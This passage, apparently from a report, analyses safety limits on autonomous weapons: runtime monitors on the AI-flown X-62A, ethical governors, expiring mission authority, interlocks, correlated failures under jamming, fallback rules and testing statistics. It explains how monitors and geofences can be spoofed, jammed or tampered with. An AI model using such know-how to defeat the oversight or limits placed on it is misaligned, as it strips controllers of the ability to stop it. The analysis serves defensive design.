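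Auto GCAS works in easier conditions than a weapon would, because mountains do not move and usually no enemy is trying to make the aircraft misjudge where they are. Even so, AFRL notes that the system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, so it depends on the same kinds of data as a geofence. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS, whereas a weapon's main computer must not be able to override its monitor.

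### AI in the cockpit

The US Air Force has tested AI pilots in the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt for experiments. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a human-flown F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation. But the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the developers added such rules before the real flights. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023), also found some expected differences between the simulations and the first flights.

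The aircraft already had "safety trips", which disconnect the experimental controls and return control to a human pilot when the aircraft reaches a limit. William Gray, a safety pilot on the programme, told The Air Current that the team did not change these while "completely unproven robots" flew the aircraft. Meanwhile, the team made more than 100,000 changes to lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

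This is good evidence that developers can quickly change a complex controller inside a protective layer that stays the same, but 21 flights are far too few to reveal a rare failure. In the flights before the dogfights, the pilots on board never had to take control from the AI. That is reassuring about the AI, but it also means those flights hardly tested a human takeover, and an autonomous munition has nobody on board to take over.

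In September 2024, a different team tested a monitor on the same aircraft with a human pilot as the unsafe controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that blends two commands instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, with *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*).

Here *e* is about 2.718, *h* is the smallest margin the aircraft would have if it began its backup turn immediately, and *β* sets how early the system intervenes. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is in metres and *β* is 0.01. With 500 metres to spare, the backup supplies less than 1 percent of the command. At 100 metres it supplies 37 percent, and at zero it supplies all of it.

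The system completed all 14 tests over five flights. In some of them, the pilot tried to cross a geofence, an altitude floor of 18,700 feet or a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft within those limits. But when the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured acceleration exceeded the 4 *g* limit by fractions of a *g*.

The overshoots show how a proof that depends on assumptions can fail in practice. Singletary and colleagues had proved that their method was safe for a simplified aircraft, modeled as a single point with simple control responses, flying without wind. The real controls responded in a more complicated way, so that assumption was slightly wrong. An extra margin would fix this problem. The geofence also depended on accurate position data, which nobody tried to falsify in the tests.

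### The ethical governor

Some researchers want a monitor to enforce the law of war as well as a commander's limits. The best-known design is in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), by the Georgia Tech roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues, Ulam and Duncan. They write legal rules and rules of engagement as logical constraints, some of which prohibit an attack while others impose obligations. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the monitor, called a governor, vetoes an attack that violates any prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled. The governor then notifies the planning software, so that it can look for another plan, and warns the operator.

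The main objection is that the governor needs correct facts. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that the robot classifies a situation correctly before it applies the rules. A rule against attacking people who are surrendering is easy to write in logic, but the governor can apply it only if another program has recognised the surrender.

The rule against disproportionate civilian harm is even harder to apply. Arkin's prototype searched for the weapon and release position that would do the least collateral damage for a given level of military necessity, so the value of the target was an input. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concluded that no known governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response was proportionate, but noted that checking constraints can give mathematical certainty and identify which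 rule blocked an action. Both points seem right. A governor can enforce a limit on estimated damage, but a person has to choose the limit, and the estimate may be wrong.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a proof that a software agent never carries out a plan it "knows" to be unethical, unless every available plan is unethical, in which case it chooses the least unethical one. This exception should matter less for weapons, because a weapon can almost always refrain from attacking, provided its designers include that among the plans it compares. Like the geofence proof, this one is conditional, but it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the situation are correct. Engineers can measure a receiver's ordinary errors in metres, but they have no comparable bound for errors about who is surrendering.

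*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) makes nearly the opposite complaint. It calls the governor a bottleneck that only suppresses attacks other software has proposed, cannot learn, and may block so many legitimate attacks that the weapon becomes ineffective. The last point is a fair warning, but for enforcing limits, it helps that a monitor can only block attacks and does not learn, because engineers have much less to verify.

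*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) surveys later designs that combine learned risk assessment with explicit rules. These designs may handle a wider range of situations, but the learned part again lacks a specification of what it should do.

### Mission authority that expires

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which turns a mission order into rules for monitoring a drone. A planner writes the order in the usual military format and pairs paragraphs with exact rules, each giving a condition, what it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. The approving officer signs the plan cryptographically, which also records who set its scope. Before launch, the rules are loaded onto a dedicated chip in the drone, which checks each manoeuvre against them even without a radio link.

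The rules can limit a mission to a set area, period and classes of target. If the drone is out of contact, its authority lapses when it reaches those limits. If an order to stop arrives, the chip enforces it in hardware. For some kinds of attack, the plan can also require separate approval from several officers, so that one compromised component can't authorise force.

Expiry is the most useful part of the scheme for a weapon that an enemy may jam, because it takes effect without a signal. But a drone with a two-hour permission that loses its link after ten minutes could keep attacking for another 110 minutes. A stricter plan could grant permission for ten minutes at a time and renew it with each signed message. The drone would then stop attacking within ten minutes of losing contact, but an enemy could disarm it by jamming it for ten minutes.

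Blycha and colleagues also want the chip to reject targeting data that fails a check of its origin or integrity. The check would catch forged or altered data, but not data that was already wrong when somebody signed it.

AULA is a design with no evidence from flight or combat. Its worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal weapons to a later paper. A chip could enforce the rules on area and time much as Safeguard does, but a rule on target class would still depend on the program that recognises the target.

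### Physical interlocks

Some limits don't need a computer. Many naval guns have cut-outs that break the firing circuit whenever the barrel points at the ship's own structure. Fuzes commonly keep a warhead safe until they have sensed physical signs of a real launch, such as strong acceleration followed by a certain time in flight. An enemy can't alter a metal cam or add a missing connection by radio.

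These devices are reliable because they are crude. A cut-out can protect the ship's own mast, which is always in the same place, but not a fishing boat that passes behind the target. An interlock can stop a bomb from arming within 300 metres of the drone that dropped it, but no simple mechanism can keep the drone away from an airport 40 kilometres from the launch site. Designers therefore use interlocks for limits that never change and software for those that change with each mission.

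### Can someone reprogram the monitor?

A software monitor can be altered like any other software. If it shares a processor and memory with the main program, an intruder who takes over one may control the other, and a faulty update could damage both. The usual precautions are to give the monitor its own chip, memory and power supply, and to have the chip accept only software with a valid cryptographic signature. Anti-tamper measures, such as erasing secret keys when someone opens the casing, make it harder to learn from captured weapons. The drone must also authenticate orders, because an enemy could otherwise forge a stop order to disarm it or a renewal to keep it armed.

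None of these measures stops the owner from removing the limits, because the owner holds the signing keys. A correctly signed update will remove a geofence if a commander wants it gone. The X-62A team kept its safety trips by choice. Splitting the keys between two offices, or having AULA withdraw a drone's authority after an unapproved software change, would make it harder to change the software secretly. But a government that wants the change can still make it, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

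Storing a monitor in permanent memory would stop anyone from rewriting it, but would also make its mistakes harder to correct. Kekatos and colleagues found a mistake in their monitor only when they generated random scenarios. It had refused a legitimate request 33 times out of 33 because two parts of it looked up the same authorisation under different names. They corrected the mistake in software. If the monitor had been on an unalterable chip, the chip would have needed replacing in every drone.

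A compromise is to fix the checking logic and some outer limits in hardware, and to load each mission's fence and deadline as signed data. The chip might reject any permission longer than 12 hours or any fence wider than 100 kilometres, whoever signed it. A careless planner can still load a fence within those limits that covers a whole city, and the monitor will enforce it.

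## When several limits fail together

Any single limit can fail, so designers usually combine several. Suppose a drone's classifier mistakes a bus outside the permitted area for a tank. The geofence should block the attack, and an operator watching the video should notice the mistake. The drone hits the bus only if the geofence and the operator also fail.

Suppose a weapon has three limits, and each fails in 1 percent of missions on a quiet test range. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, missions. An army that flew 1,000 missions a year would expect this about once in a thousand years.

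### Why the failures are not independent

In war, one attack can weaken every limit at once, so the limits may not fail independently. Failures are independent if knowing that one limit has failed gives no clue about whether the others have. That may be roughly true on a quiet test range, where a loose connector in the navigation unit has nothing to do with a tired operator.

To continue with invented numbers, suppose 20 percent of missions meet heavy electronic attack, which raises each limit's failure rate to 30 percent. All three limits then fail in 2.7 percent of those missions (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). That is 0.54 percent of all missions, or one in 185, and the army would have about five such failures a year. Missions without heavy attack add almost nothing to the total.

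Even good records of each limit's failures would not show how often all three limits fail together unless they also recorded which failures coincided. Each limit fails in 6.8 percent of missions. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together in about 0.03 percent of missions, but the actual rate is about 17 times higher.

Even 0.54 percent is optimistic, because it depends on the failures being independent within the missions under attack. If the jamming that defeats the geofence always cuts the operator's link too, having both limits gives no more protection against that jamming than having one.

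| Assumption | Missions on which all three limits fail |
|---|---|
| Quiet range, independent failures | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Average failure rates, independent failures | 1 in 3,200 |
| A fifth of missions under attack, failures independent within them | 1 in 185 |
| The same, but two limits always fail together under attack | 1 in 56 |
| The same, but all three always fail together under attack | 1 in 17 |

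Combining limits is still worthwhile. In the third row, a drone with all three limits is about 12 times less likely to lose all its protection than a drone with only one. But based on the quiet-range figures, the expected improvement was 10,000 times.

Engineers who assess nuclear plants often assume that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable all the safeguards at once. If that share is 10 percent, three safeguards that each fail 1 percent of the time will all fail together about 0.1 percent of the time. Records of past breakdowns help engineers estimate the share, but no such records exist for a method of attack that the enemy has not yet used.

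Counting limits can also exaggerate the protection, because each limit prevents only some mistakes. If the bus is inside the permitted area, the geofence doesn't protect it, and only the classifier and the operator do. If friendly forces are using a captured tank inside the area, only the operator protects them, because the classifier correctly identifies it as a tank.

### One event, several limits

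*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) illustrates common-cause failure with the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the backup diesel generators started as planned. The same earthquake then sent waves more than 40 feet high over the 30-foot flood walls, disabling 12 of the 13 generators. The plant's designers had prepared for an earthquake, a power cut and a flood, but not for an earthquake that caused the other two.

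Jamming is the most obvious way for several of an autonomous weapon's limits to fail together. As a drone approaches a defended target, it gets further from its operator and closer to the enemy. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is 20 kilometres away and a jammer transmitting at the same power is 2 kilometres away, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the operator's when it reaches the drone. A second transmitter on the same vehicle can drown out satellite navigation. The drone then loses both its supervision and its position fix close to the target, where it has to decide what to attack.

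Drifting off course also makes a drone more likely to attack vehicles outside its permitted target class, even if its camera is unaffected. If the drone drifts from empty fields towards a town, it will examine many more civilian vehicles, so the same classifier will cause more wrongful attacks.

Other events can disable combinations of limits in less obvious ways.

| Event | Limits it can weaken |
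|---|---|
| Jamming of the radio link and satellite navigation | Supervision, area |
| A spoofed position | Area, and supervision if the operator's map shows the position the drone reports |
| Smoke or fog | Target class, supervision by video, and area if the drone navigates by camera |
| An outdated intelligence file | Target list, exclusion zones, and the operator's judgement if it rests on the same file |
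| A faulty update to a processor that runs everything | All limits enforced in software |

An enemy has good reason to look for these shared weaknesses. Defeating a camera, a radio and a navigation unit separately takes three kinds of equipment and three sets of specialists, while attacking a power supply or data file that all three depend on may take only one of each.

Designers can respond by choosing limits that depend on different things. Jamming does not affect a clock set at launch or the limit imposed by a munition's single warhead. Scharre favours the approach of C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software blocks fire around friendly aircraft, and an operator also confirms each target. Crews who defend ships and bases are usually connected to their weapons by cable and can disable them by hand, so jamming cannot cut off their control.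 The software block and the operator's check are still not fully independent if both rely on the same radar.

### Abort, ask or carry on

A weapon that detects that it has lost its link or position needs a fallback action, and every available option has a serious drawback.

If munitions abort when jammed, the enemy has an easy defence. Suppose an army launches 100 munitions and the enemy jams 60 of them. Suppose also that jamming raises the share of attacks that hit the wrong target from 1 percent to 10 percent.

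| | Launched | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed munitions abort | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Jammed munitions carry on | 100 | 94 | 6.4 |
| Jammed munitions abort, and the army launches more | 236 | 94 | 0.9 |

With these invented numbers, the army can avoid five or six wrong attacks by using 136 more munitions. Some armies would accept that near a town, but few would in an empty desert. The army would need fewer extra munitions if its drones could fly home and try again, and more if the enemy noticed that jamming works and bought more jammers.

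To ask for approval, the weapon needs the link it has just lost, though the loss may not be complete. Scharre points out that capable militaries can use jam-resistant links with limited range and bandwidth, which might let someone in a nearby aircraft approve targets. The weapon could send a still picture instead of live video. A 50-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second, which is acceptable for a parked radar but too slow for a car about to turn a corner. The drone could also climb or turn back until it regains contact, but it may lose the target in the meantime.

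Carrying on keeps up the attack but abandons the limit, just when the enemy is interfering with the weapon. How dangerous this is depends on what the weapon may still do. Scharre distinguishes three settings for an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact:

- *Fail-safe*: it attacks only targets that people approved beforehand, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- *Fail-dangerous*: it attacks only approved targets, but may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
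- *Fail-deadly*: it may also attack new targets that nobody has approved.

These settings cover a lost link but need another rule for a lost position. A fail-safe drone with no usable position may still attack a tank that its pilot has marked on the screen, because its camera can follow the tank. It should not attack stored coordinates, because it can no longer locate them.

A designer can therefore match the fallback to the failure. A drone might continue for ten minutes against already approved targets if it loses its link, and stop looking for targets if its position becomes too uncertain. This avoids aborting every mission at the first interference, but it works only if the weapon detects the problem, so a successfully spoofed munition would not start its fallback.

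### The rule on lost links

In 2012, the Department of Defense issued a rule on lost links that required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be what Scharre calls fail-safe. It dropped the rule in 2023, with effects that varied from case to case.

| When the link fails | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| A drone keeps chasing the tank its pilot chose | Allowed | Allowed |
| It picks a new tank because its makers built in that mode | Forbidden for a semi-autonomous weapon; an autonomous one needs senior approval | Needs senior approval as an autonomous weapon |
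| It picks a new tank because of a design flaw | Breaks the rule on lost links | Breaks only the general duty to minimise failures |
| An approved autonomous munition keeps searching within its area and time | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| An uncrewed boat fires by itself at an attacking boat | Needs senior approval | Exempt from senior review if an operator supervises it |

Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. That description is fair for most of these cases, but not for the uncrewed boat. Whether the boat qualifies for the exemption depends on two definitions.

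The Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to step in even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and failure includes jamming and degraded communications. Together, these definitions mean that a boat whose gun keeps firing after jamming has cut off its operator is not operator-supervised and needs the senior review. A boat that stops firing would qualify, but an enemy could then disarm it with a jammer. This reading is not explicit in the directive, and a programme office in a hurry might prefer a looser one.

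The directive's clause on time and area does not settle the matter either, because losing the link triggers the clause only if contact with an operator was one of the intended constraints.

### From jamming to onboard autonomy

Scharre predicted in 2016 that jamming might push militaries towards fully autonomous weapons, or towards supervised ones that default to attacking when communications fail. The war in Ukraine has partly confirmed this.

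A pilot who steers a small drone by video needs the picture until impact. Both armies put jammers on vehicles and in trenches, so the picture often failed in the last few hundred metres. Designers changed radio frequencies, and the other side adjusted its jammers to match. Terminal guidance offered a solution because the drone then needs the radio link only until the pilot has marked a target.

This keeps the drone semi-autonomous as long as the pilot can recognise the target before the jamming starts. If a jammer reaches out to 3 kilometres but the camera can only lock on from 1 kilometre, the drone has to fly 2 kilometres without a lock after the pilot loses the picture. The drone can abort the attack, or its software can choose the target. An army that extends the reach of its jammers therefore pushes its opponent from semi-autonomous drones towards drones whose software chooses the target.

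Jamming makes onboard autonomy attractive, but designers have another option. Both sides fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video that radio jamming cannot disrupt. The pilot stays in control to the end, though the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag and its length limits the range.

An army might also cut the link deliberately, so that nobody can hack the weapon through it. Scharre thinks this would be a strange choice, because malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and without a link the owner can't stop a weapon that has gone wrong.

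### The same flaw in every weapon

Mass production copies one mistake into many units. Scharre recounts that when eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Each aircraft had the same software, so spare aircraft of the same type would not have helped.

A shared flaw can make a large number of mistakes much more likely without raising the average number. Suppose 1,000 drones each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking the wrong thing. The expected number of wrong attacks is one, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. Now suppose instead that a shared flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making all 1,000 attack the wrong thing. The expected number is still one, but the chance of ten or more is now one in a thousand.

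Once a flaw appears, the damage depends on how fast the weapons attack and how long people take to stop them:

wrong attacks = attacks per hour × share that are wrong × hours until shutdown.

If weapons make 40 attacks an hour and a quarter of them are wrong, a shutdown after six hours allows 60 wrong attacks, while a shutdown after one hour allows ten. The supply of munitions limits the total number of attacks. An army that doubles its rate of attack has to halve its shutdown time to keep the number of wrong attacks the same.

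Those hours include several delays. Someone has to learn that an attack went wrong, which may take a while if the drones send back no video. Then someone has to work out that it was not a one-off error. Headquarters has to stop further launches, and it may be unable to recall munitions already in the air.

Scharre calls the harm that a weapon can do before anyone corrects it its damage potential, and compares four weapons that could all use the same faulty radar seeker:

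- The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar the crew has chosen. It has little chance to find a wrong one, and the crew can simply stop firing.
- The Harpy can also make only one mistake, but it searches a wide area for hours. (Scharre put its endurance at over two and a half hours, well below the nine that Allen later gave.)
- A hypothetical drone that asks before each shot might make a single mistake before its controllers intervene.
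- The same drone without that requirement could go on attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

The weapons could have equally reliable seekers, so a failure rate alone would not distinguish them. An army also has to add up the damage potential of all the copies of a weapon in use at once.

Small failure rates mislead people for a similar reason. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over 60 Patriot batteries, and the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between the batteries and friendly aircraft. Scharre points out that a system wrongly firing in one of every 10,000 encounters would have sounded safe but could have caused hundreds of shootdowns.

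He argues that people are less prone to mass failure because they differ, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. This is mostly persuasive, but soldiers who share a false map or a bad drill can also make the same mistake, as the Patriot crews did through their shared habit of trusting their system. People still have an advantage because one of them might question the map or the drill.

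Stock exchanges have an automatic substitute for such doubt. After automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down almost 10 percent within minutes in May 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre notes that war has no referee who can pause it, so militaries need to build their own circuit breakers. An army could launch drones in batches of 20 and wait for evidence from each batch before sending the next. It could also run different recognition software on different drones. However, launching in batches slows the attack, and a second program costs money and may make the same mistakes as the first if both were trained on the same pictures.

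The 2023 directive addresses part of the delay. Before the weapon is fielded, the senior reviewers must verify that its developers have shown they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They must also verify that someone monitors changes that could cause failures. Rapid updating shortens repair time but would also spread a bad update just as quickly.

The Autonomous Warfare Command that Vincent described could make shared flaws more common if uniting the Pentagon's drone programmes leads to fewer designs and common software. The command could also shut drones down faster, because one commander could ground every drone of a type. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain of software between sensor and weapon as a weapon system in its own right. A flaw in that chain could affect drones from different makers, so grounding one type would not be enough.

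### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. His theory concerns systems that are both complex, so parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before people can respond.

His main example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

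The theory implies that adding safeguards to a weapon can create new accidents, because each safeguard can interact with the weapon's other parts. The standby procedure that preceded the second Patriot shootdown is an example. A geofence, a link monitor and an automatic return-home function might each work alone, but together they might send a jammed drone back over its own troops while it is still searching for targets.

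However, calling accidents "inevitable" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because any accident with a constant probability above zero will happen eventually, whether that takes a month or 10,000 years. A commander needs to know how often accidents will occur and how bad they will be, but the theory gives no rate. Its advice to loosen the coupling is more useful. Scharre argues that human approval does this by separating each attack from the next, which leaves time to notice that something is wrong.

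Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some institutions run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents. They credit experienced staff, constant attention to small failures, and a willingness to defer to whoever knows most. The US Navy's submarine force, a leading example, lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of design, inspection and testing. In the next 40 years it lost one submarine, which the programme had not certified.

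That is an impressive record, but Scharre doubts that many militaries could match it across all their autonomous weapons. These weapons also face an enemy who adapts to fixes, unlike the leaks and bad welds that SUBSAFE guards against. And high-reliability organisations rely on experienced people who can depart from procedure when it stops making sense, but no such person can intervene once a munition without a link has been launched. The approach can still improve work done before launch, such as checking target lists and grounding drones after a near miss.

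In *Machine Failing*, Ding criticises both schools for starting with what a military does with its software after it enters service, although contractors and procurement officials may have made the decisive mistakes years earlier. He cites the Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that failed in 1991 to stop an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would leave the computer running so long.

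Perrow's theory explains that case poorly, since engineers understood the flaw and could fix it. Better discipline in the battery would not have helped much, because the crew did not know what the software's developers had assumed. Ding proposes involving operators early and revising the software often. For a weapon's limits, engineers would ask crews who face jamming what they want a drone to do when its link fails, and only then choose the fallback action. But each revision could also introduce a new flaw into every copy of the software.

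### Incidents that an enemy provokes

An enemy usually interferes with a weapon to protect a target, but may also want it to hit the wrong thing. Senator Gallego (2026) raised this possibility in his June letter to the defence secretary. American forces depend on other countries for bases and for permission to fly over their territory. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians or allied soldiers there, the host government might withdraw that permission. An enemy could therefore gain more from causing one such accident than from destroying the weapon.

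The letter asked whether the department had assessed this threat, how it would balance the threat against rapid adoption, and whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons based in or crossing their territory. A summary from Senator Gallego's office (2026) describes the concern as adversaries who "deliberately cause or exploit" incidents. Exploiting an incident is easier than causing one, because an enemy only has to publicise an accident it did not cause.

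To provoke an incident, an enemy might place a transmitter that imitates a radar on a weapon's target list beside a clinic, or falsify a munition's position reading so that it searches over a village. Scharre uses the term "behavioural hacking" for one version of this, in which the enemy exploits a weapon's predictable behaviour without breaking into its software. This is a difficult problem for designers because commanders need a weapon to be predictable to keep it within limits, but that predictability also helps an enemy work out how to mislead it.

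Gallego gave no example of a provoked incident, and no confirmed case involving an autonomous weapon is public. But the stray drones that damaged a Latvian fuel depot show why such an incident is plausible. A minister lost his job because of them, and it is still unclear whether Russia steered them there. A government accused of killing civilians would find it just as hard to prove that someone had deceived its weapon, especially if the proof required releasing secret software or flight records.

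The danger may be greatest before a war. Scharre warns that an autonomous drone on patrol in a crisis could attack a legitimate military target when nobody intended to start fighting. Someone who wanted a war could try to trigger that attack by switching on a radar of the kind the drone targets.

The choice of fallback action also depends on whether an enemy can deliberately provoke failures. If a munition aborts when jammed, an enemy can easily stop it but cannot use jamming to make it kill bystanders. Letting it continue makes it harder to stop but increases that risk. An army defending its own territory in a desperate war may accept the risk, but a country whose forces operate from other countries' airfields has more to lose from it.

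## What testing can show

To choose sensibly between a munition that aborts when jammed and one that carries on, an army must know how often each would attack the wrong thing. Trials can measure this for common failures in conditions that testers can reproduce, but they reveal much less about rare failures or failures that an enemy causes on purpose.

### From code to combat

Testers usually start with the cheapest tests and work towards the most realistic. For a drone that is allowed to attack tanks inside a geofence, the stages might look like this.

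| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code analysis | Engineers inspect the program or prove parts of it correct | Mistakes in the logic of the fence or the timer | Faults outside the program, and requirements nobody wrote down |
| Simulation | The software flies thousands of artificial missions | Bad combinations of known conditions | Anything the simulator leaves out |
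| Developmental trials | Engineers fly the drone on a range | Parts that don't work together | Ordinary crews and a realistic opponent |
| Operational trials | Soldiers use the drone in mock missions | Confusing screens and bad procedures | Rare failures |
| Red-team tests | A team tries to defeat the drone | Particular ways to defeat it | How often an enemy would succeed |
| Monitoring after fielding | Analysts study records from exercises and combat | New conditions, and failures that the trials missed | Missions that send nothing back |

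Lawyers also review the weapon, and engineers repeat the earlier stages as the design changes.

Operational trials matter because a weapon can meet its specification and still be of little use to soldiers. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 after several scandals, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). One involved the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun that had failed tests. The defence secretary cancelled the gun in 1985 after further poor results in operational trials. It had cost about $1.8 billion by then.

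### The Pentagon's testing rules

The testing section of Directive 3000.09 covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however they are purchased and whether or not the Pentagon's central test offices oversee them. The Department of Defense requires realistic trials, repeated cyber tests and analysis of unanticipated behaviour. For weapons that use AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

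The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, divides the data for an AI program into four sets. Developers train the program on the first set and tune it with the second. They share the third with the testers so both sides measure the same thing. The developers never see the fourth, which has no items in common with the others and includes unfamiliar examples. Without the fourth set, a program that recognises tanks might score well only because it had trained on the same tank a few frames earlier in the same film.

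Secret test pictures become less useful as developers act on the results. If testers report that the program misses snow-covered tanks, and developers retrain it to fix this, the secret pictures have indirectly shaped the program. According to the manual, the secret set should grow over time, which helps as long as the new pictures stay secret too.

According to the manual, training is partly random, so the same pictures can produce different programs on different runs. Trial results therefore apply to one trained program, not to the method that produced it. Compressing the program to fit a drone's smaller chip can also change its behaviour, so testers have to consider the effects of compression.

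The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, or generative AI. The department plans to add both when test procedures mature. A drone that learned to dodge interceptors by reinforcement learning still has to meet the directive's general requirements, but its testers will not find a test procedure in the manual.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists difficulties in testing these systems, including requirements that are too vague to test and AI components whose performance is unknown in untested scenarios. It also notes that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to the designers, developers and testers.

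### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong thing on a fraction *p* of its missions. If the missions are independent, the chance that *n* trials in a row go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

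| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 82 years |

The second column gives upper limits, so the true failure rates may be much lower. But a clean record is limited evidence of reliability. A weapon that fails on average once in 200 missions has a better than one-in-five chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If an army flies 10,000 missions a year, a failure rate below 1 percent still allows up to 100 wrong attacks a year.

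A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. One failure in 300 trials therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below 1.6 percent, and testers would need about 470 trials in total, with no second failure, to get the limit back below 1 percent. This gives a programme short of money a reason to explain the failure away, for example by blaming the range equipment.

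Trials are rarely independent. Suppose testers fly 30 missions at each of ten sites. Missions at the same site tend to go well or badly together because they share weather, soil and target vehicles. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per site and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 trials give about as much information as 77 independent ones, and if none fail, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 to 3.9 percent. The correction is rough when there have been no failures, but it shows why a hundred flights over the same field on the same afternoon add little information.

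Testers can learn more from each trial by staging the situations in which a drone might cross its limits. If a drone comes near its fence on one mission in 100, then 300 ordinary missions test the fence about three times. Sending the drone straight at the fence on all 300 would test it 300 times. If it turned back every time, that would suggest the fence fails in less than 1 percent of approaches, and so on fewer than one mission in 10,000. The estimate per mission assumes that drones approach the fence on only one mission in 100. A spoofer could push every drone towards its fence, and might also make the fence fail more often.

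### What simulation can add

A computer might fly 300,000 simulated missions in a weekend. If none goes wrong, the testers can be confident that the simulated weapon fails less than once in 100,000 missions. How well this result applies to the real weapon depends on how closely the simulation matches reality.

Small omissions from a simulator matter when the claimed failure rate is tiny. Suppose the simulator is accurate for 99.9 percent of real situations but omits the other 0.1 percent, and the drone picks the wrong target in one in ten of those omitted situations. The real failure rate is then at least one in 10,000, ten times the claimed limit of one in 100,000, and running more simulated missions would never reveal it.

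Testers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real flights. If it predicts that 5 percent of drones will miss and 12 of 100 real drones miss, the simulator is almost certainly wrong. Seven misses would be consistent with the prediction, but also with a true rate of 10 percent. This kind of check works for common events, but directly checking a predicted rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 real flights, and the simulator was meant to make those flights unnecessary.

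Engineers can partly solve this problem by measuring a receiver's ordinary errors, the wind and the scatter of falling bombs thousands of times, then simulating how often these combine to carry a bomb over the boundary. They have to know all the important factors and how these vary together. They also have to make assumptions about the extremes, because a few thousand ordinary readings give little evidence about the worst one in a million.

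This approach works much less well for recognising targets in pictures, because nobody knows which details of a simulated tank affect the classifier. Differences between simulation and reality have appeared in the X-62A flights and in outdoor tests of adversarial patterns. A good score on a set of pictures can also be misleading. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, cautions that technical measures of a program may not correspond directly to the system's performance in operations.

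The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to verify and validate simulations before using them to complement live data, with particular attention to how faithfully they represent the weapon and its surroundings. The department's two central test offices also jointly issued the *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* in May 2025. The manual calls for simulations to cover infrequent and dangerous conditions. Live trials can't cover these conditions well, which makes simulation sensible but also leaves testers with little real data to check the simulations against.

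### An enemy chooses the conditions

The calculations so far assume that future missions will resemble the tested ones. That assumption can be reasonable for weather if the tests sampled it well, but it is less reliable against an enemy, who looks for the drone's weaknesses in conditions that nobody tested.

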